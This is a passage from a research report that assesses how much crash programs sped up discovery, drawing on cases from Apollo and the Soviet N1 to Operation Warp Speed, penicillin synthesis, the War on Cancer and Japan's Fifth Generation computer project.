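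The second decision was to fly the Saturn V with every stage working from its first launch. George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight office, ordered this "all-up" testing in November 1963. Rocket engineers usually flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top and added working upper stages on later flights.

The Saturn I shows how long the older method could take. It first flew in October 1961 but did not reach orbit until January 1964, when it carried a working second stage, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*. The Saturn V reached orbit on its first flight, in November 1967, and carried astronauts on its third. If the Saturn V had also taken 27 months to get from first flight to orbit, it would have reached orbit in February 1970, after Kennedy's deadline. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the Saturn I also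 had to wait for its second stage to be ready.

A forecast from the time gives a similar upper limit. In September 1963 two NASA engineers told Mueller that the first landing attempt would probably not come until late 1971. The landing came a little over two years earlier. All-up testing accounts for much of the difference, but NASA also made other changes after the forecast.

### The fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in their Apollo spacecraft. NASA's *Effects of the Apollo 204 Accident on Schedule and Cost*, an extract from a Senate report, put the delay to the first crewed flight at 17 or 18 months, but it turned out to be about 20. The landing probably slipped by less, because the lander and the Saturn V were also behind schedule and work on them continued. NASA's estimate of the program's total cost rose by $472 million, mainly because the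 launch schedule had lengthened. This fits General Schriever's view that delay is itself expensive.

It is harder to say how much haste contributed to the fire. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure, along with flammable materials and vulnerable wiring, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly. NASA had used pure oxygen safely in earlier spacecraft, so part of the danger came from a practice that predated the rush. But the contractor had delivered this spacecraft with more than 100 planned changes unfinished, and a program with more time could have waited for them. Any estimate of what Apollo gained by moving fast should therefore include the three deaths and the months of redesign as losses due at least partly to haste.

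### The Soviet program

The Soviet government approved a lunar landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Its rocket, the N1, was already under development, but its original purpose was vague. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind the first satellite and the first human spaceflight, won approval for a heavy rocket in 1960 partly by suggesting military uses that the military did not want.

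| | Saturn V | N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload to Earth orbit | About 130 tons | 95 tons (planned) |
| First-stage engines | 5 | 30 |
| Ground test of the complete first stage | Yes | No |
| First flight | November 1967 | February 1969 |
| Record | 13 launches, 1 partial failure | 4 launches, all failures |

The payload figures come from *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (Erickson, 2018). All four N1 rockets failed before the first stage finished burning. The second, launched on July 3, 1969, fell back and destroyed one of the two launch pads less than three weeks before the American landing.

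Korolev's quarrel with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, did lasting damage. Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which was cheaper and could lift more. Glushko insisted on toxic propellants that can be stored in a rocket at ordinary temperatures, as missiles require. In July 1962, the same month NASA announced it had chosen lunar-orbit rendezvous, a commission of dozens of experts unanimously backed Korolev. Glushko refused to build the engines. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, invited both men and their wives to his country house to try to make peace between them, but failed.

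The work went instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer whose organization had never flown a rocket engine. Kuznetsov had trouble getting access to test facilities because most of the country's best ones were busy with Glushko's missile engines. Glushko joined Vladimir Chelomei, another rival of Korolev, in proposing a competing Moon rocket. While more than 500 organizations were working on the N1, the government also funded this competing rocket, which it did not cancel until 1968. The Soviets also planned a flight around the Moon as a separate program from the landing, with a different rocket.

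Soviet officials often approved several projects for the same purpose because each designer had powerful patrons and few officials could judge the proposals. Rival design bureaus then built hardware before the leadership chose what would fly, as Lindroos explains in an account of the Soviet lunar programs.

### Division, money or a late start?

The late start is enough to explain why the Soviets lost the race, but not why the N1 was still exploding in November 1972. If they had moved as fast as Apollo from August 1964, a cosmonaut would have landed in the autumn of 1972. Counting from September 1962, when the N1's basic design was settled and serious work began, the landing would have come in late 1970.

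Lack of money is a large part of that explanation. Erickson reports that the Soviet Union spent about twice the American share of national income on space but far less in absolute terms. Erickson also cites a higher estimate of $49 billion for the Soviet lunar effort, but that figure reflects the smaller Soviet economy, so it is a better guide to the burden than to how much the program could buy. The military, which controlled much of the funding, wanted missiles, and two successive defense ministers opposed going to the Moon. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* attributes the decision to skip ground tests of the first stage to a lack of money and time.

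That omission probably caused the N1 to fail. Both the N1 and the Saturn V flew with all their stages live from the first launch, but NASA had already fired each Saturn V stage on a test stand. Kuznetsov's engines turned out to be good. His team kept improving them after the government suspended the N1 in 1974. An American company used two on a new rocket in 2013, although one of the stored engines caused a launch failure the following year. More testing in the 1960s might have made the N1 work without any change in who directed the program.

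Still, division made the shortage worse. It spread a small budget over competing projects and deprived the N1 of the country's most experienced engine designer. According to Smithsonian magazine, the disorganization mattered at least as much as the late start. The historian James Harford, whom Erickson interviewed, attributed the failure to a lack of money. No one has estimated how many months better organization would have saved, and the Soviet record can't be used to measure the effects of division and poverty separately because each made the other worse.

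The Soviet failure is also poor evidence against competition itself. American companies competed for Apollo contracts, and the losers dropped out or worked on something else. Vasily Mishin, who took over the N1 after Korolev died in 1966, later blamed monopoly, secrecy and political dealing, and called for open competition judged by independent reviewers. The Soviet program lacked a body that could end a contest and enforce the decision. NASA had that power without employing most of the engineers itself, so the comparison is stronger evidence for central direction than for merging teams.

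### How much sooner?

NASA's plans from before Kennedy's speech give the best indication of when a slower American program would have reached the Moon. Its ten-year plan of December 1959 placed a human landing some time after 1970, so Kennedy's goal brought the landing forward by at least several months and probably by several years. But the plan assumed that later presidents would fund it, and without Kennedy's decision the landing might have come decades later. No country has landed people on the Moon since 1972, even though the United States had shown how to do it.

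Very little of that saving can be attributed to pooling, because the United States had no second Moon program with a similar budget and divided leadership for comparison. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper about AI by Levin and Maas, describes projects like Apollo as shortening a path of more than ten years to eight at most, but this is a loose definition, not a measurement. The two decisions of 1962 and 1963 are the best evidence that central direction helped, since both required one authority to overrule specialists across many organizations. Together they plausibly saved one to three years. A well-run alliance of separate agencies might have made the same choices, but more slowly.

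Apollo is even weaker evidence about discovery, because most of the work was engineering toward a goal that physics already allowed. The closest it came to a search was fixing a fault in the F-1 engine, in which the burning gases could start to oscillate and destroy the engine. No theory could predict which designs would be stable, so engineers set off small explosives inside running engines and changed the injector, the plate that sprays in the propellants, until the disturbance died away. This took hundreds of full-scale firings over several years. Glushko had met similar oscillations in a large liquid-oxygen engine in the early 1950s and had turned to other propellants. Money for repeated tests made the American approach possible, and would have done so under any organization that could pay for them.

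### One goal and one customer

The economists David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued in 2010 that Apollo and the Manhattan Project are poor models for research on climate change. As Gross and Sampat summarize the argument, both programs had a specific technical goal and a single customer, the government. New energy technology has to suit many users with different needs, many of whom would have to replace equipment they already own. Private companies would do much of the work of deploying it, and several governments already fund the research without a shared way of setting priorities.

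NASA decided what the Saturn V had to do, paid for it and flew it. It never had to make the rocket cheap enough to sell or useful to anyone else, and it stopped using it after 13 launches. A central director can choose quickly in that situation because success has one definition. When a technology has many users, quickly backing one design may leave most of them with something they do not want.

Gross and Sampat write that they "basically agree" but object to treating the Manhattan Project as the only wartime model. OSRD ran dozens of programs at once for several armed services and some Allied governments. It also had to persuade commanders to change their methods, and sent scientists into the field to help. They consider OSRD a better guide for problems with many goals and many users.

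Their reply supports central coordination more than pooling, since OSRD left most research with separate contractors. The reply is also limited, as they acknowledge, because OSRD's users were mostly military organizations fighting the same war. A civilian technology spreads only if private buyers choose it, and a research agency has much less influence over them.

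## How much earlier did vaccines arrive because of Operation Warp Speed?

The best available estimate is that Operation Warp Speed brought widespread vaccination in the United States forward by about three months by building factories early. The program had no part in inventing the leading vaccines, and the first one might have been ready at nearly the same time without it. It was deliberately modeled on the Manhattan Project, as Robert Kadlec, one of its designers, confirmed in an interview for D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. Although a Covid-19 vaccine is a civilian product, the US government avoided the problem of many separate buyers by purchasing doses for the whole country.

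| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
| January 13 | Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design of Moderna's vaccine |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives it |
| May 15 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| December 11 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |
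| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
| January 31, 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses to the government |

D'Souza and colleagues write that the program cut a typical ten-year timeline to ten months. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, claimed it did in six months what normally takes seven years. Both figures compare the program with ordinary vaccine development, but the right comparison is with vaccine development in 2020 without the program. Every developer was working quickly that year, with or without American money, and Moderna's vaccine had been in human trials for two months when the program began.

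### The designs came first

The virus that causes Covid-19 enters human cells using a surface protein called the spike. Vaccines train the immune system to recognize the spike. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines do this with messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The injected mRNA causes the body's cells to make the spike, and the immune system responds to it.

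Two older lines of research made this possible. Injected mRNA breaks down easily and can provoke inflammation, so scientists had spent years learning to modify it chemically and enclose it in tiny particles of fat that carry it into cells. The other line of research concerned the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. Antibodies work best against the earlier shape, and researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that changing two of the protein's building blocks locks it in place before it changes. Moderna and Pfizer both used this method.

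Much of the earlier work had public funding, and D'Souza and colleagues think the program could not have moved so fast without it. But the funding system also missed some of the most important work. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) that the German company BioNTech hired the mRNA researcher Katalin Karikó when she could not get university or government funding. BioNTech later designed the vaccine that Pfizer tested and sold. Tabarrok supported the program from the start but argues that it reveals little about how to speed up discovery, because it made no discoveries.

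Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of getting the virus's sequence and gave the first volunteer a dose 63 days later. Discovery was therefore finished four months before Operation Warp Speed existed. The remaining work was to test whether the vaccines worked and to make them in quantity.

### Overlapping the trials

A new vaccine normally goes through the same series of tests as a drug. Human trials usually involve fewer than 100 people in phase 1, dozens to hundreds in phase 2, and hundreds to thousands in phase 3. Companies often pause between phases to study the results, partly because each phase costs more than the last. They also tend to wait for proof that a vaccine works before building large factories.

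In 2020 the companies kept all these steps but overlapped many of them. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, collected details from the six companies in the program. One said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. Five companies had begun phase 3 by January 2021, all of them before completing phase 1. At least three started testing their vaccines in people before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies at the same time as the human trials or relied on results from other vaccines made with the same technology. One company already had more than ten safety studies of such vaccines.

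The risk was mainly financial, since every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before testing thousands. But to save time, one company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and chose one that seemed likely to work. It accepted that the dose might be higher than necessary, in which case the same amount of material would make fewer doses while supplies were short.

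The FDA's emergency authorization procedure also saved time. An application for a full license typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last injection, but for the December authorizations the agency accepted a median of two months. The procedure alone may therefore have brought vaccination forward by up to four months. Any developer could have used it even if Operation Warp Speed had not existed.

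A Phase 3 trial compares infections among people who received the vaccine and people who did not, so it cannot finish until enough of them have caught the disease. No one could eliminate this wait, but doubling the number of participants roughly halves it, and the government helped shorten it by paying for very large trials. The program also ran a shared network of trial sites and laboratories with common procedures, which *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes. Infections rose to record levels in late 2020, which shortened the wait further.

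Tabarrok credits the program's purchases, trial funding, factories and relaxed rules with saving "months, even years", but gives no calculation. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much later the first authorization would have come without the program.

### Six candidates

The program supported six publicly announced vaccines, two for each of three technologies.

| Company | Technology | Status at the end of January 2021 |
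|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Authorized for emergency use |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized for emergency use |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | In phase 3 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | In phase 3 |
| Novavax | Protein | In phase 3 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | Not yet in phase 3 |

Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless altered virus to carry the instructions for the spike into cells. Protein vaccines contain the spike itself, usually with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. American regulators eventually cleared four of the six for use.

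A model from the time shows why variety mattered. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated each candidate's chance of success by multiplying four probabilities. As of August 2020, they put the chance that any vaccine against the virus was feasible at 0.9. The chance that a technology would work was 0.6 for mRNA, which no approved vaccine had ever used, and 0.8 for viral vectors and proteins. The chance for the particular version of the technology was 0.8, and for an individual vaccine in phase 3 it was 0.5. Success meant large-scale production as well as a good trial result. An mRNA vaccine in phase 3 therefore had a chance of

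0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.22.

Candidates that share a technology tend to fail together. The next table applies these probabilities to different portfolios, assuming for simplicity that every candidate is in phase 3 and that vaccines of the same type use the same version of the technology.

| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One mRNA vaccine | 22% |
| Two mRNA vaccines | 32% |
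| Four mRNA vaccines | 41% |
| Two mRNA and two viral-vector vaccines | 60% |
| Two of each of the three types | 74% |

Replacing two of four mRNA vaccines with viral-vector ones raises the chance of success from 41 to 60 percent, at no extra cost if all four cost the same. Even the full set of six would have had about a one-in-four chance of producing no successful vaccine. Ahuja and colleagues say they may have been too pessimistic. But if their estimates were roughly right, the program was both well designed and lucky, and judging its method only by the result would overstate its reliability.

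In the model, mRNA also had a lower chance of success than the older technologies. A government that could afford only the candidates most likely to succeed might therefore have left out the two mRNA vaccines that finished first.

### Paying for factories and doses

The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense, which ran the program together, had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. D’Souza and colleagues put the whole budget at $18 billion. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* gives $29.2 billion for vaccine purchase orders, a figure that presumably includes later purchases.

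The government could cover the cost of a company's trials and factories in advance, whether or not the vaccine worked, or promise to buy doses if it succeeded. Most of the contracts combined the two.

Ahuja and colleagues recommended paying companies mainly in advance because paying only for success could cost the government much more. Suppose production capacity costs $100 million and a company's vaccine has a 20 percent chance of success. If paid only on success, the company would need at least $500 million to break even on average. A company with a 50 percent chance would need only $200 million, but a government that could not tell the two apart would have to offer both $500 million. Paying for the capacity directly would cost $100 million per company. Ahuja and colleagues would still have made companies bear part of the cost, to discourage those with no realistic chance, and would have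 kept a reward for speed.

Even with funding, manufacturers could not immediately get scarce supplies. One waited 4 to 12 weeks for items it could usually get within a week. By December 2020 the government had given 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders, much as the Manhattan Project's AAA rating had done. It also sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent 16 Defense Department staff to two factories as quality inspectors. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants.

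### Pfizer and Moderna

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the first two vaccines to finish. Both used the same technology against the same virus and went through the same regulator, but their developers had very different relationships with the government.

Moderna designed its vaccine with NIH scientists, built on earlier NIH-funded research, and had federal help with its trials. Pfizer took no development money from Operation Warp Speed. The government agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses if Pfizer produced a working vaccine, and Pfizer built factories at its own risk. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's.

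This suggests that a large company could move as fast as the program's best-supported candidate without federal development money. The program may still have helped Pfizer, because a guaranteed sale of $2 billion made it safer to spend heavily in advance. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, received development money from the German government. Moderna was a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market. Without federal money, it might have run a smaller trial or built less capacity, and its vaccine might have come months later. Pfizer's example is therefore good evidence about the date of the first vaccine but weaker evidence about the second.

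Foreign vaccines also suggest that rapid development was possible without the program. China and Russia developed their own without it, and several countries were using them by 2021. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had begun, so that date isn't comparable with the American ones. The program supported AstraZeneca's vaccine, but scientists at the University of Oxford had designed it and begun testing it before the program started. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did.

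All these developers had the virus's published genetic sequence. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) compare its publication to the Tizard mission, which brought the magnetron to America. As with radar, sharing one piece of information early helped many separate groups begin work. Without the US program, at least one effective vaccine would probably still have appeared within a few months of the end of 2020.

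### When the doses arrived

An authorized vaccine does little good until there is enough of it. The program's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It met that date, and Americans began receiving doses on December 14, 2020. But by January 31, companies had released only 63.7 million doses, which was 21 percent of the goal and 32 percent of the 200 million due under contract by the end of March. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the program and its successor eventually provided enough for everyone eligible in the country.

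Production was late by the program's own standard, but probably much earlier than if companies had waited for trial results. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that this wait normally delays large-scale vaccination by at least six months after approval. Starting early saves the time until approval or the time needed to prepare production, whichever is shorter. For example, if approval is six months away and a factory takes eight months to prepare, starting immediately saves six months.

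Ahuja and colleagues used this reasoning to make the closest available estimate of months saved. In early 2021 they compared three cases: no capacity built before approval, the capacity actually built, and the larger capacity their model had recommended in August 2020.

| Capacity built before approval | US vaccination complete | World vaccination complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | September 2022 |
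| Actual amount | July 2021 | June 2022 |
| Recommended amount | March 2021 | October 2021 |

The actual early investment saved three months in the United States, worth an estimated $390 billion, or about 20 times the program's budget. The saving is smaller than the six-month delay in starting large-scale vaccination because it measures how much sooner vaccination would finish.

This estimate covers only one of the program's tools, building factories early. It may credit the program with too much of that tool's effect, because it doesn't separate factories the government paid for from those Pfizer built at its own risk. The dates are forecasts of when supply would allow vaccination to finish, and they come from a model that assumes how much time early construction saves. Vaccination did not finish on the predicted date because by the summer of 2021 many Americans were declining available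 doses. The estimate also leaves out any time the program saved in testing, which would add to the program's effect.

According to the same model, spending more would have saved a further four months in the United States and eight months worldwide. That depends on whether manufacturers could have expanded quickly enough. Many industry experts thought supply had hard limits, although capacity at the end of 2020 was higher than early forecasts.

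Castillo and colleagues calculated the global value of different amounts of vaccine production capacity, measured in courses. A course is the full set of injections one person needs. In their model, half the capacity is available in January 2021 and the rest in April.

| Yearly capacity (billion courses) | Global benefit ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
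|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Expanding capacity from one billion to two billion courses a year saves rich countries 15 months, while going from four to five billion saves only a month and a half. Castillo and colleagues estimated existing capacity at three billion courses a year and valued it at $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 per course. Companies were selling courses for $6 to $40, so ordinary sales gave them little reason to build as quickly as the world needed. The $17.4 trillion is the value of all vaccine capacity worldwide, not of one American program. The calculation also assumes that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, and few other research projects address losses that large. It shows why governments could reasonably pay for factories that might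 never be used, but it doesn't measure how much money speeds up research.

### Was central direction necessary?

The program pooled decision-making, while scientists stayed with their own companies. Slaoui and General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, could make most decisions across several agencies without asking permission. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers preferred this arrangement to the fragmented federal structure that preceded it. Their testimony is useful evidence of delays inside the government, though their companies benefited from the program.

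Slaoui said later that he wished Pfizer had been more open with the government. Pfizer still developed its vaccine quickly, which suggests that a vaccine's development could succeed without close central control.

Europe's vaccine purchasing shows that countries can pool their buying and still invest too little. The European Union bought vaccines jointly for its member countries, but Ahuja and colleagues describe its investment as conservative. The United States and Britain, acting separately, each risked billions of dollars on several candidates. Ahuja and colleagues also point out that countries don't need a central buyer to spread their risk, because they can buy from one another's companies. They do see advantages in joint planning and shared investment in supplies.

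There was no decentralized program with the same budget and priority to compare against, so nobody can say how much of the three-month gain came from central direction. Several agencies signing the same contracts could probably have achieved most of it. Central direction mattered more where companies competed for the same vials, chemicals and technicians, since someone had to decide whose order came first.

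### Research outside the program

Gross and Sampat found much less coordination in the rest of American Covid research. During the Second World War, OSRD's medical committee looked for gaps and duplication and divided scarce penicillin among researchers. They knew of no equivalent body in 2020. Their main example of duplication is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many separate trials tested as a Covid treatment. A limited number of patients were willing to join trials, so each redundant trial could slow another that might have found something useful.

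Gross and Sampat saw the same problem in research on masks, school closures and how the virus spread. This work was scattered across agencies and sometimes chaotic, and they knew of no body that set its priorities or combined the results into advice. They think an organization like OSRD might have been useful, especially in the early months.

The case for the dispersed response rests on its size and range. By April 2021 researchers had written more than 130,000 academic articles on Covid, and much of the shift to new topics happened without specific direction from the US government. The needs were also more varied than an army's. Hospitals needed better ways to manage patients, restaurants needed ways to operate safely, and nobody could report what each of them lacked, as generals could for an army. But the quality of the research was uneven. Some papers were later retracted, and other researchers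 kept using their results.

A count of articles doesn't measure how quickly useful answers arrived, and no one has measured how long the duplicated trials delayed them. But coordination probably would have helped most where studies competed for something scarce, such as trial patients. Two teams analyzing the same public data on school closures wasted some effort, but neither prevented the other from finishing.

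## Where did crash programs fail to speed discovery?

The Manhattan Project, wartime radar, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed are famous mainly because they worked. Judging crash programs by these examples introduces selection bias, because programs that failed are less likely to be in the sample. If four out of ten crash programs save five years each and the other six save nothing, the average saving is two years, but people who remember only the successes will expect the next program to save five.

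In their paper on when a crash program might produce AGI, Levin and Maas name five projects as the most comparable precedents: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics facilities. All five reached their goals, and Levin and Maas see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. Their list omits an American AI program of the 1980s that fell short, which they describe in a footnote, and this omission weakens their argument.

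Selection also happens before a program starts, because managers prefer problems they expect to solve. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that the leaders of OSRD, the wartime research agency, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, so they concentrated on applying what scientists already knew. Even OSRD's complete record would therefore overstate what a crash program could do for a problem picked at random. Gross and Sampat leave open whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. The cases below are well-documented disappointments, plus one success that involved a rival, so they can show how programs fall short but not how often.

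### Penicillin, grown and synthesized

OSRD's work on penicillin is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Several companies, including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, worked on both routes to the drug, growing it in mold and making it chemically.

The main problem with growing penicillin was producing enough of it. In 1941 scientists from Oxford took their work to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff knew how to grow mold throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface. Pfizer had been making citric acid in much the same way since 1923 (Swann 1983, *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*). The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1, so the cost of treating one patient, who needed about a million units, fell from about $200 to less than $10.

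Penicillin output had reached nine billion units a week by October 1943, according to Short (2021) in *Antibacterial Warfare*. Over the next twenty months it grew about 17-fold, to nearly 650 billion units a month. The figures from Gross and Sampat imply 1,500-fold growth, but their starting figure of 425 million units a month for December 1943 is far below Short's for October and probably belongs to an earlier month.

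Chemical synthesis of penicillin was attractive because the penicillin grown in tanks was impure and expensive, and because biochemists in the United States and Britain were confident they could do it. More than a thousand chemists at 39 laboratories took part, according to *UM Does Big Things*, a University of Michigan history. The American participants included nine companies, Cornell and the University of Michigan. By December 1945 the chemists had no practical process, and the US government withdrew its support.

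For most of that time the chemists disagreed about the structure of the molecule they were trying to make. In a 1943 paper the Oxford group reported a test result that indicated sulfur, but left sulfur out of both formulas it proposed. Swann suggests that earlier publications denying the presence of sulfur may have misled them. Late that year two Oxford chemists proposed that the molecule contained a ring of four atoms, which would be strained and easy to break. Merck's chemists could not confirm this. British and American molds were also producing slightly different penicillins, which made the problem harder. X-ray studies at Oxford settled the structure only by January 1945.

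The program did not fail completely. Time's *Man-Made Penicillin* describes a Cornell team that built on the wartime research to make a few crystals of one type of penicillin. But nobody could synthesize enough to supply patients. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, began again in 1948, when almost everyone else had given up. According to Corey and Roberts in *John Clark Sheehan*, he compared the task to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards". His small group succeeded in 1957. In the crucial step, they closed the molecule's fragile ring with a mild reagent they had introduced two years earlier for joining amino acids. The wartime chemists had therefore lacked a necessary tool as well as knowledge of penicillin's structure.

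Better pooling might have helped a little. The explanations that Gross and Sampat collect for the wartime failure to synthesize penicillin include poor information sharing between the British and American teams and a shortage of penicillin to experiment on. But the participants published their results in a large volume in 1949, and synthesis still took another eight years, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The delay might have been shorter if more than one group had been trying.

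The comparison is limited because OSRD's synthesis contracts were mostly token agreements that provided no money. The companies were already doing the research and paid for it themselves. The failure is therefore evidence about what many skilled chemists could achieve with some coordination, but not about what a large government budget could have bought.

Running both routes at once may also have had a drawback, because some companies allegedly hesitated to build fermentation plants that a synthetic process might soon make worthless. But knowledge from the synthesis program later helped chemists modify natural penicillin to make drugs that worked against resistant bacteria. Those drugs reached patients in the 1950s and after, too late to serve the program's purpose.

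### The search for a malaria drug

The search for malaria drugs was different because researchers could test many chemicals without understanding exactly how a successful one would work. The search became urgent in 1942, when Japan seized Java and cut off most of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD's medical committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but only 80 of them went on to tests in people.

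The drug soldiers actually took was atabrine, which a German company had developed and sold before the war. Troops disliked it because it could discolor the skin and upset the stomach, and it was rumored to cause impotence. American researchers had to find out whether these effects came from the drug itself or from the way American companies made it. After they established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

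The best product of the large search, chloroquine, became a very important treatment after the war but arrived too late to be used in it. German chemists had already made chloroquine in 1934 and set it aside as too toxic. The program therefore did speed up the work of learning how to use a known drug. Testing thousands of compounds in parallel did not remove the steps that had to be done one after another before a promising chemical could be trusted in people.

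### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked for a concentrated effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Gross and Sampat list the resulting program among those inspired by the Manhattan Project. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act that December. The act set no date for a cure, but a 1970 congressional resolution had called for conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder, rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976, more than doubling after inflation.

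There was no general cure by 1976. In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war on cancer, because the death rate from all cancers combined, adjusted for the aging of the population, was still rising. They acknowledged real progress against several uncommon cancers. By then the institute had adopted a new goal of halving the death rate by 2000, which it missed by a wide margin.

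Defenders of the program point out that the cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by the early 2020s. Some of the money also paid for basic biology. The program's most centrally directed part looked for viruses that cause human cancer and found few, but research on animal tumor viruses led to the discovery in 1976 that normal cells carry genes that can become cancer-causing. Drugs aimed at the products of such genes began to reach patients around the end of the century.

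This is a good defense of spending on cancer research, but it does little to justify the crash program. A large part of the fall in deaths came from people smoking less, and nobody has worked out how much later the new drugs would have come if funding had grown more slowly. The program's advocates had promised quick cures from existing knowledge, but that knowledge was insufficient, and the money eventually produced some of what was missing.

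### Japan's Fifth Generation

Two government programs tried to speed up AI in the 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The name referred to generations of computer hardware, the first of which used vacuum tubes. A committee had chosen the project's goals from 1979 to 1981, in well over a hundred meetings.

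The planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge. They based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Conventional computers carry out instructions one after another, so the planners wanted new hardware with about a thousand processors working in parallel. They aimed for 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second.

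A new central institute in Tokyo did the research, with young engineers on loan from the major computer companies. The next table uses the figures in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 |
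| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's total cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and its staff as around 100 engineers. That cost was a far smaller share of Japan's economy than the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's was of the US economy.

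The project reached its main technical target. Its first programming language, Prolog, was poor at running many tasks at once, so researchers designed a new one and built the parallel machines and their operating system around it. The machines passed 100 million inferences per second. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel called the project "an outstanding success", but admitted he might be biased because he had shared its vision from the start. He added that by an economist's standard it would be a total failure, since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero.

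Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* report that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. That week the government offered the software free to anyone, but few people could use it at first because the full system ran only on the project's own machines. A two-year follow-on project had to adapt it for ordinary computers.

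The most concrete of several competing explanations is the choice of special hardware. Bibel noted that by the time a specialized machine was ready, general-purpose ones might have improved enough to match it. The *Times* blamed persistence with a plan that looked wise in 1982 but no longer matched the industry's direction ten years later. These two explanations are compatible, and both point to a drawback of central direction. Separate companies would probably have tried different approaches and dropped the bad ones sooner.

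Shapiro (1992), another outside evaluator, emphasized the applications. In this account, the project showed that its approach was practical but not that it was clearly better than others, partly because little time was left to develop applications and partly because their developers did not need them for their own work. This explanation is plausible, and American radar, by contrast, gained a lot from close contact with its users.

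Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project did not fail, because its purpose was basic research for the international community rather than industrial competitiveness. The planning history partly supports them, because MITI had wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to contributing original science. The project also trained hundreds of engineers. But the planners had set out to develop a new kind of computer that would overcome the limits of conventional ones, and hardly anyone adopted it. A basic research purpose makes the spending easier to justify, but it isn't evidence that the project sped discovery.

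### Strategic Computing

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, spent about $1 billion on it from 1983 to 1993. The plan covered research ranging from chips to machine vision and speech, and tied it to three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Each product depended on advances in AI that the plan had scheduled.

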